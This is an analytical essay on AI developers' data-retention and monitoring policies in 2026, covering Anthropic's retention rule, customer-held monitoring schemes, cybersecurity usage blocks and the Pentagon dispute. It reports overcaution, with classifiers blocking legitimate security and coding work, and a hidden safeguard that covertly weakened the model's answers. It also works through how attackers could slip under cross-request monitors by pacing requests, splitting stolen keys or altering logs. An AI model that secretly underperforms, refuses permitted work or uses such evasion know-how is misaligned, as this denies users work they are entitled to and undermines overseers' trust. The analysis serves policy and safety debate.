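None of these examples involved customers' data. In the largest, the contractor case, keeping exchanges for only 30 days would have let Anthropic review about one month of the eleven-month gap, or some 12 million exchanges if the volume was steady. Someone who takes this case as a reason for retention should therefore want a period much longer than the 30 days Anthropic chose for customers. That period matches its standard terms.

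Customers might also doubt Anthropic's controls on their stored data, because the gap was the company's own error and lasted for nearly a year. Anthropic concluded that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely. That is a reason to keep records that would help it find them, but equally a reason to worry about a hospital's records while Anthropic holds them, since a mistaken setting could affect an access control as easily as a classifier.

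Retaining data also helps only if someone examines it. Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2 percent of requests in some of its internal traffic, and according to the same security blogger, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in that traffic. A monitor that chose requests at random at that rate would have about a one in four chance of reading at least one of the 150 requests in the example above. For covered models, Anthropic uses automated systems to assess the retained data, which is better if they cover most of it.

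### The cost to customers and to Anthropic

Within a day, Microsoft had stopped its employees from selecting Fable 5 in their internal version of the company's coding assistant, though it was offering the model to its own customers. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported that employees could still use all other Claude models because those still operated under ZDR. Reuters noted in its account of the story that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the new terms. One concern was that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, and that its investigators, who work for a competitor, might then see confidential information (Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*).

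The ARC Prize Foundation refused for a different reason. It runs ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning tests, and keeps some of the questions private so that developers cannot prepare their models for them. It requires ZDR agreements from every provider whose models it tests, so Anthropic's promise not to train on the stored data was not enough. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, which meant that a rule intended to improve safety prevented one independent measurement of what the model could do. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*).

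Some programmers objected to how much data the rule would capture. In a Hacker News discussion, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter pointed out that a coding agent sends the model so much material that "all traffic" can amount to a company's entire codebase. The commenter also objected to Anthropic's statement that it would delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases", reading it as permission to keep anything for as long as it wanted. The exceptions are narrower than that, because Anthropic limits them to flagged content and legal duties. But Anthropic also decides what its systems flag, so customers cannot know in advance which conversations it may keep longer.

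The advisory firm Forrester told its clients that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements and had no opt-out (Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026)). It also warned that any of a company's software suppliers could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. This second point may be more troubling for the hospital, which can refuse to use Fable 5 itself but may also send patient notes to a transcription service that runs on Claude. If the service turns on retention in its own account, Anthropic will hold the notes for 30 days, and the hospital will find out only if its contract with the service requires notice.

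In the August Risk Report, which Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule. It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but considered retention essential for defending against sophisticated attacks. OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering ZDR with its most advanced models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses had declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, but gives no figure.

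A company that wanted customers' data for commercial reasons would be unlikely to choose a policy that drives away customers and forbids training on what it collects, so the policy is some evidence that Anthropic's motives are not commercial. But Anthropic does have one commercial interest in monitoring across requests, which is preventing distillation. In distillation, rivals copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. Anthropic considers such an attack successful only when it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, so a successful attack almost by definition spans many requests. The company treats distillation as a safety problem because a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Distillation also threatens Anthropic's revenue, and the promise to use stored data only for safety does not rule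 out uses that protect revenue as well.

### A broken promise or a new condition

Forrester and Anthropic largely agree about what happened but describe it differently. Forrester wrote that using a Mythos-class model voids a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic. As Anthropic describes it, existing agreements are unchanged for models not on the list, and customers who want a covered model accept an additional condition.

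The facts mostly favor Anthropic's description. It did not start storing requests to models that customers already used under ZDR, and customers had to turn on retention before sending anything to Fable 5. By contrast, when the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025, the order covered messages that people had already sent expecting them to be deleted. Anthropic's customers knew the terms before they decided what to send, and a promise of deletion is meant to protect that decision.

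It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke any particular contract, because large customers negotiate their own terms. An agreement that promised zero data retention (ZDR) for all of Anthropic's services, including future ones, would support a customer's complaint, but one that covered only listed models or features would not. ZDR had also never covered every feature.

Yet customers had reasons to expect more than the narrowest reading of their contracts. A company that spends months negotiating ZDR, connecting its software to Claude and training its staff usually expects to move to better models as they appear. Anthropic benefited from that expectation when it sold the service, and customers had already invested in its products when it introduced the new condition. This is a mild form of Kydland and Prescott's flood plain problem. Customers can leave, but switching will cost them something,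 and Anthropic's terms offered them no compensation.

The rule is therefore best described as a new condition, one that showed customers how little Anthropic had promised about the future of ZDR. People who want tighter commitments could reasonably ask developers to state how long ZDR will remain available and whether it will cover new models. Those who prefer looser ones can answer that Anthropic could not have responsibly promised this in 2024 or 2025, since it did not know how capable its models would become. A developer could partly satisfy both groups by promising ZDR for each model for a fixed period and promising nothing about the next model. Anthropic has in effect left future models open without guaranteeing a period for existing ones, because nothing in its published category prevents it from adding an older model.

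### What the September threat report adds

The best public evidence about actual attacks is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which closely resemble the attacks described in the case for retention. One group with links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Another, based in China, saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped. These operations lasted for long periods and involved a great many requests, so Anthropic probably could not have understood them by looking at one request at a time.

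However, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are not subject to the new rule. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was distillation, so the report is not evidence that 30-day retention on covered models has stopped a cyberattack. It does show that Anthropic could investigate long campaigns with the logs it kept under its earlier terms. Supporters of the rule can cite those logs as proof that retention is useful, though critics can reply that Anthropic managed without the data of its ZDR customers.

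Several things could explain why the report contains no cyberattacks carried out with the newest models. Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful tasks. The models had also been available for less than three months of the period, with an interruption in June. Attackers may have preferred cheaper models that were good enough, or they may have succeeded without Anthropic noticing. The report would show no cases under any of these explanations, so their absence is weak evidence for or against the rule.

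The remaining evidence is the statement in the August Risk Report that Anthropic caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests. This is plausible, and it fits the arithmetic and the stolen keys in the September report. But "several" is too vague to show how large the problem is, and catching an attack across many requests may not require 30 days of full text. Anthropic could make a stronger case by publishing how many attacks it first noticed in stored conversations, how old the earliest useful request was, and how many of the attacks a running total of classifier scores would have missed. If most of the useful requests were less than a week old, the company could offer the hospital a much shorter period with little loss of security.

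## Monitoring data that the developer does not hold

A developer can look for patterns across requests without storing them if the customer stores them and lets the developer's software read them. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19, 2026, and Anthropic announced another, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. CX Today described Anthropic's move as backing away from its 30-day retention rule after businesses objected. OpenAI's preview probably did not prompt Anthropic's move, because Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plan only a day after the preview, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and Anthropic had by then consulted many customers.

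### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose the hospital has zero data retention (ZDR) and uses PSP. When its software sends a request, OpenAI's classifiers check that exchange in isolation, as they already did for ZDR customers. The request and answer stay in storage that the hospital controls. An automated system then reads related exchanges together to detect problems such as someone who keeps probing the safeguards or an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop.

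If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but no content. The hospital gets the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the account, and the hospital can appeal by sharing whatever records it chooses. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* noted that the scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

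OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its API documentation listed ZDR with PSP as an option and cited an appendix of the white paper, without giving the paper's date. Customers who want this option must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

The same documentation describes an arrangement with a similar name, Private Retention with PSP. OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reads them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can move a ZDR customer to this arrangement for particular models by giving advance written notice. The published terms for Private Retention require only this notice, whereas the Safety Retention clause requires a severe risk. A hospital that chose ZDR could therefore learn that OpenAI will keep its patient notes, and would have to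 accept this or stop using the model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes EFS as three controls that customers can turn on separately. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypt it with keys it manages, and have automated systems do all of Anthropic's reviewing. These systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

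Each control is optional, so two companies can both use EFS on quite different terms. A company that chooses automated review without its own storage would presumably leave its logs with Anthropic or a cloud provider. The hospital therefore still needs to ask where the notes are stored, even if its transcription service says it uses EFS.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each flag arrives as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load these cases into the software it already uses for other alerts, then open its own logs to see what happened. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

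Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on November 23, the day Bonifacic (2026), *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, was published. The beta did not yet include Microsoft's cloud. Customers have to apply, and applying does not guarantee access, according to the form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page. EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data.

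| | PSP with ZDR | EFS with all three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer | The customer |
| What does the software read? | Related requests and answers together | A rolling window of requests and answers |
| What does the developer receive? | Category and severity of the alert | Not specified in the announcement |
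| Who reviews flagged content? | The customer | The customer |
| Who can act on an alert? | The customer and OpenAI | The customer; Anthropic's role is not specified |
| Status in late November 2026 | Listed as an option for approved customers | Public beta for eligible customers |

A shorter rolling window lets an attacker safely send more requests a day. With the invented numbers used earlier, an attacker who can safely send three requests a day against a 30-day log could send 16 a day against a one-week log. Reports differ on the window's length. DeepLearning.AI's comparison said the 30-day requirement would stay, while The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

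### The interim arrangement

Until EFS is ready for them, eligible organizations may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under ordinary ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts those that qualify, and others can ask to be considered. Some companies that build products on Claude may also offer the option to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. The arrangement does not cover the Mythos models. Anthropic still applies its usage policy and checks each request with classifiers as it arrives, but it does not keep the records it would need to examine past requests together.

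Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse," so misuse is only one possible reason. The published terms set no notice period and offer no compensation, so Anthropic can use this escape clause with almost no penalty. That is easier to defend here than in a permanent contract, because Anthropic described the arrangement as temporary from the start and the alternative was the 30-day rule. Even so, a hospital that builds a service on the arrangement should be ready to move to EFS or an older model at short notice.

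The arrangement is also evidence about how necessary the 30-day rule was. Anthropic had called retention essential against sophisticated attacks, yet it let selected customers use the same models without retention for at least twelve weeks. These customers are established organizations using the models internally, so Anthropic may consider them unlikely attackers. But it had also justified retention by citing thieves who use legitimate customers' keys, and a bank's key is at least as valuable to a thief as anyone else's. Anthropic seems to have accepted some extra risk for a limited time and kept the power to end the arrangement if the risk proved too high.

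Commercial pressure probably affected who got the exception. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers using these models. It also notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was expected to go public. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies could threaten to take their business elsewhere, while people who might suffer from an undetected cyberattack had no comparable way to influence the decision.

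### Whether anyone can check what the software does

OpenAI promises that its staff cannot read the stored conversations, but its software has to decrypt the text to judge it. DeepLearning.AI raises this objection to both companies in its comparison, and quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describing the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you." According to Anthropic's list of charges, customers pay for reads and for data leaving their storage, which suggests that the monitoring systems fetch conversations from the customer's account to examine them.

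The hospital therefore has to trust that the software sends out only alerts. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technology that could reduce the need for trust. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip, where even the machine's owner cannot read its memory. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Together, they would let the hospital release its key only to a program that it or an auditor had inspected.

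Tetali also lists software updates among the unresolved challenges. They are particularly difficult when a new kind of attack appears, because OpenAI would want to change its detection software within hours. If the hospital has to inspect every new version, it may still be inspecting when the attack ends, but if it accepts updates automatically, it again has to trust what OpenAI says they do. A developer might partly avoid this problem by committing to strict limits on what the program can send out while remaining free to change what it looks for. The hospital could then accept a new detection rule without worrying that patient notes would be sent out with the alert.

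Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considered PSP's design entirely feasible but difficult to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its system or the criteria its software uses to decide that something is unsafe. OpenAI's white paper may answer some technical questions about PSP, but it can't replace an audit because it is the company's own account of its design.

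### When the customer is the attacker

These designs work well when someone has stolen the hospital's key, because the hospital wants to catch the thief. Its staff can also tell an intruder from a colleague hired to test its defenses, while Anthropic's investigators might have to guess.

Alerts sent to the customer work less well if the customer is a company that attackers set up and that passed the eligibility checks. The attackers then learn from an alert that the software has detected them, and perhaps which of their methods it detected. Under PSP, OpenAI at least learns the category and severity and can restrict the account. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go "directly to the customer" but does not mention whether Anthropic gets a copy. If it does not, its main defenses against such a customer are the eligibility checks and the classifiers that examine each request.

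Attackers who control the storage could also delete or alter the records before the software reads them. A developer can detect this by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, a short code that does not reveal the text but will no longer match it if anyone edits it. A missing or altered record would then be grounds for suspicion. However, the fingerprint cannot restore the record, and a customer that holds the keys can always refuse to hand them over.

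Most difficult cases will probably involve an honest company and a dishonest or careless employee. The company will usually want to stop the employee, but it may not want to tell anyone else, especially if the employee attacked a competitor or if disclosure could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's own investigators would have had less reason to keep quiet. Anthropic replies that customers in regulated industries said their own staff must review flags, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports and their staff already have clearance.

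Gogia said of OpenAI's version that ZDR had moved the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank can investigate for itself, and may prefer to. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A small hospital may have one or two people handling all its security alerts, and they may never have seen an attack carried out by AI agents, whereas Anthropic's investigators have seen many.

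The developer may also never hear what the customer learns. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use data stored under EFS to train models or classifiers. This protects the hospital, but if its staff discover a new attack technique in their logs, Anthropic can build a defense for everyone else only if the hospital tells it. Anthropic could encourage customers to report new attacks by promising not to close their accounts for having been the victims.

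### Patterns across several customers

Storing each customer's data separately may make it harder to link the accounts of an attacker who splits requests among several customers' accounts. Suppose the software sends an alert when the estimated probability of misuse reaches 50 percent, which takes 115 requests in the earlier calculation. If we ignore traffic from the keys' owners, an attacker with keys stolen from ten organizations could send 114 requests with each key, or 1,140 in all, without triggering an alert.

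Both companies say their systems address attacks across accounts. OpenAI's preview mentions people who "coordinate across accounts", and Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts". A large customer may have hundreds of accounts, so either system could monitor across accounts while examining each customer separately. Neither announcement explains whether the system can also combine evidence from different customers.

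It could do so by sending the developer weak scores as well as alerts. The developer would add up the scores of accounts that it had other reasons to link, such as a shared network address. But it would also receive information about many innocent requests, and even a score can be revealing. If a drug company's biology scores suddenly rose, someone at OpenAI might guess that the company had begun a new research program. Lowering the threshold for sending signals makes it easier to catch attackers who use several customers' keys, but also reveals more about everyone else to the developer.

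### What "zero retention" now means

Before these systems existed, the developer normally kept no copy of a ZDR customer's request, and no one else had to keep one. With PSP or EFS, a copy has to exist for as long as the monitoring needs it. OpenAI's promise that it "does not retain" prompts and answers after processing them is still true of PSP with customer storage, but customers who understood it to mean that no copy would remain no longer have that assurance.

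The loss may be small for a bank, which probably records its employees' work already. It matters more to an organization that had deliberately avoided keeping logs. A law firm that once kept no record of its questions to a model now has logs of them to protect from intruders, and its opponents in a lawsuit could demand those logs, subject to the usual protection for privileged documents.

DeepLearning.AI pointed out that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the developer could obtain logs held by its customers. The 2025 preservation order did not affect ZDR customers, but logs exist under PSP, and OpenAI's software can read them. US courts can order a party to produce documents it controls and can subpoena documents from others, so customer storage may change whom a court orders to produce the logs without preventing their disclosure. If only the hospital has the keys, it can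 at least contest the order directly, which OpenAI's API users could not easily do in 2025.

A more exact name would help. "Customer-held retention with automated monitoring" is clumsy, but the hospital would learn from it that a copy exists, who has it and that software reads it. OpenAI is fairly candid in using the label "Private Retention", which shows that something is retained. Developers that keep using "zero data retention" for several arrangements make it harder for customers to compare promises and for anyone to notice when a promise has changed.

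### Keeping scores and no content

Under a stricter kind of deletion, nobody would keep the text, and the developer would store only a label for each request, such as its subject and the severity of any risk. This costs little and leaves little data for thieves to steal or courts to demand. It can also work well against known attacks. If someone who has never mentioned software security sends 200 requests in a night that are all labeled "attempt to bypass safeguards", the labels alone justify a warning and perhaps a temporary block.

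Against a new attack, labels have the same weakness as the running total of scores discussed earlier, and the reason can be put exactly. Suppose a classifier gives each request x a label s(x), choosing from 20 subjects and three levels of severity. There are then 60 possible labels, which carry less than six bits of information. Later, researchers discover a new attack and want to know g(x), whether a past request used it. They can work out g from the stored labels only if

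s(x) = s(y) always implies g(x) = g(y).

If one request with a given label used the attack, every request with that label must have used it. An attack that the classifier labels "medical, no risk" breaks this condition, because thousands of doctors' requests carry the same label.

An investigator also needs facts that even a correct label leaves out. The label "Cybersecurity, severe", for example, does not identify the system under attack, so no one can warn its owner. It also does not show whether the model refused or whether the attacker already had a stolen password. When an attack is new, investigators may not yet know which details matter, so they cannot ask for better labels in advance.

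Developers could keep a richer signal, such as an embedding, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A team could compare stored embeddings with that of a newly discovered attack to find similar past requests. But the more an embedding preserves, the more of the original text a thief may be able to reconstruct from it. It would be misleading to imply to the hospital that embeddings contain no patient information.

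Customer-held logs have an advantage over labels because they preserve the text of conversations. When researchers discover a new attack, the developer could ask the hospital to run an improved detector over the stored conversations, if the design allows it and the records are recent enough. Labels would still be useful for customers who refuse to keep logs and for periods the logs no longer cover.

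## Usage policies, hidden restrictions and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A usage policy is a developer's published set of rules on what people may do with its models. It mostly limits customers, unlike data terms, which limit what the developer may do with customers' requests. It also gives the developer grounds for blocking requests or closing accounts. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn users, restrict their access or cut them off if it suspects a violation, without having to prove one.

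Customers also treat the policy as a commitment. A company that builds a product on Claude will assume that what the policy allows today will still be allowed next year. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of its contract with each user, but the commitment is weak because Anthropic writes the policy and has announced that it will update the policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks". Anthropic faces no set penalty for making changes, though it may lose customers.

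This freedom does less harm here than it would in a deletion promise, because the hospital can stop sending requests if Anthropic changes a usage rule. Companies that have built a product around a use that Anthropic later forbids have the most to lose.

### Rewriting the rules on hacking

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a new section of its usage policy covering attacks on computer systems. Claude had gained tools that let it act on its own, including one that controls a user's computer and one that works in a programmer's terminal. Anthropic warned that these could lead to "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks", according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Customers had a month before the changes took effect on September 15 (Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*). On October 21, 2026, ConductAtlas,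 an archive of company terms, saved a copy of the version dated November 12, so customers had at least three weeks' notice of that version (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*).

Most of the rules describe what an attacker achieves without specifying the technique. For example, they forbid creating malware and building automated tools to break into many systems without permission. Someone who does either with a new method still violates the policy, so Anthropic can close the account without changing the rules first.

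The section is now headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization". Tech Edition gave the 2025 heading without the words "Without Authorization". The policy now explicitly allows security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. The employee who tests the hospital's defenses therefore complies with the policy when she attacks the hospital's network, while a thief who types the same requests violates it.

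This is a reasonable rule for people, but a classifier cannot easily apply it. The tester differs from the thief in having permission, which exists outside the conversation and which anyone can claim to have.

### What Fable 5 blocks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the June shutdown, it published a list of the security work that the model's classifiers should block. Much of this work is dual use, meaning it can help both attackers and defenders.

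| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
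| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

The second row includes most of what the hospital's tester does. The usage policy permits penetration tests, which are authorized attacks that show a system's owner how a real attack might succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly use some of the techniques in the first row, and it notes in the policy that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. The tester can therefore rely on the policy to keep her account open, but some of her work may still be blocked.

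Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A broad rule is quick to introduce because a developer can block everything that resembles a new attack before understanding the attack well, but narrowing the rule takes longer. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic explained that it had put coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision afterwards.

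Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 practical coding tasks, gives an idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and the older Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5. The loss was small partly because Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent by itself. On work that only the newest model can do, switching to the older one would reduce performance much more.

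Some blocks are plain mistakes. In April 2026, a programmer asked an earlier Claude model about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a program's code. The programmer got back an error message about "violative cyber content" and described the incident in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026).

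Whether a broad block is worthwhile depends partly on how many defenders it stops for each attacker. If 1 in 1,000 requests for help with penetration testing came from an attacker, blocking them all would stop 999 legitimate requests and one malicious one. That makes sense only if the malicious request would do more than 999 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, which might be true of an attack that shuts down a hospital. But if the attacker can get the same help from another model, the block prevents almost no harm, and the defenders still go without help on all 999 requests. Anthropic takes this into account when people ask Fable 5 to find flaws, and aims to block only searches that other widely available models could not perform. It makes no such allowance for penetration testing.

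### Checking who the defenders are

A developer can partly avoid this problem by verifying who its users are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security workers. The program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026, four months after Fable 5's release.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing and has a target of two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each of these applicants with the US government and has no target time for decisions.

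This resembles the tight tariff ceiling with verified exceptions that Beshkar and Bond studied, except that in the first two tiers the company that set the ceiling also verifies the exceptions. A drawback is that verification can exclude or delay legitimate testers. A small testing firm without a recognized credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. To use the program for clients such as the hospital, it needs a further approval, which takes about a week. A hospital that learns of a dangerous flaw today might wait three weeks for its testers to get full access, while attackers face no such delay. The firm may get the lower tier in the meantime.

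Vetted accounts are also more valuable to thieves. Anthropic therefore requires participants to accept data retention unless they have an exemption, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived API keys even in the lowest tier. It may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Defenders get more capable models but have no assurance that they will keep access during an emergency.

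### The restriction that users could not see

Users of Fable 5 can at least see when one of these safeguards has blocked something. When the model was released on June 9, 2026, it also had a restriction that users could not see. This restriction applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind Anthropic makes, including help with building training infrastructure or designing specialized chips.

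Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The methods Anthropic listed were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and making small adjustments to the model's weights. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

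Anthropic had disclosed the rule in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but it did not tell users when it was applying the rule. A researcher could receive a deliberately weakened answer and conclude that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

Critics noticed the restriction within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Its apps now tell users when they switch a flagged request to Opus 4.8, and API customers receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change at the front.

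*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible safeguard must be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, cause fewer false alarms and be ready sooner. This argument is serious because someone who sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt needs to know which ones failed, and a plausible but weak answer hides that.

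### Whether to adapt and whether to say so

Much of the criticism did not separate the question of whether Anthropic may restrict such work at all from the question of whether it must tell the people affected. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using its best models to build competing ones, and that its mistake was to hide the restriction. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude for this purpose. Anthropic was also worried about speeding up developers whose models might be just as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards.

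Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's, which would increase its power. Visible notices do not address this objection. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

The figure of 0.03 percent understates the case for telling users, because people whose requests Anthropic never touched also have reason to doubt their answers. If the hospital asks Fable 5 to help train a small model on its own scans and gets poor advice, it cannot rule out that Anthropic's classifier mistook the project for frontier research. If the block were visible, the hospital would know to complain or use another model. Anthropic warned that the visible version might cause more false alarms, but users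 can report those, and few would have reported a hidden one.

Secrecy also weakens Anthropic's other promises, because customers cannot check a promise of full effort if the company sometimes withholds effort without telling them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, praised the quick correction but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust (Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

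A developer can publish a restricted category in advance and tell users each time it blocks a request, while keeping secret which features of the request triggered the classifier. Attackers still learn that an attempt failed, so the developer loses some protection. A newly discovered attack might justify delaying the notice briefly, but it would not have justified Anthropic's original design, which had no end date.

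### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the restrictions on its use of Claude removed. Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree on different terms with government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

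In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the later appeals ruling, which gives these dates. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

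On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company (Mayer Brown, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*, 2026). The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also stops contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, so it affects companies outside the dispute.

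Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26 while the case continued. In August, the court ruled largely for Anthropic on free-speech grounds, because the government had based the designation on the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

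The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. MeriTalk reported that it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

### Is the power to restrict a model a security risk?

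The law in the Washington case covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that continued use of Claude presented such a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation already under way. The Pentagon was therefore uncertain whether Claude would work when needed.

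This reasoning is strong because it considers the problem from the user's position. If software refuses an order in the middle of an operation, the developer's principled reasons do not help the commander. Supporters of the Pentagon can also argue that elected officials and the courts should decide which military uses are acceptable, since voters cannot remove a company's executives.

Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The other acts the law names are mostly those of an enemy, and "otherwise manipulate" could also be read to mean a hostile act. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals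 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The law allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measures are reasonably available. An industry association also objected that the decision widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

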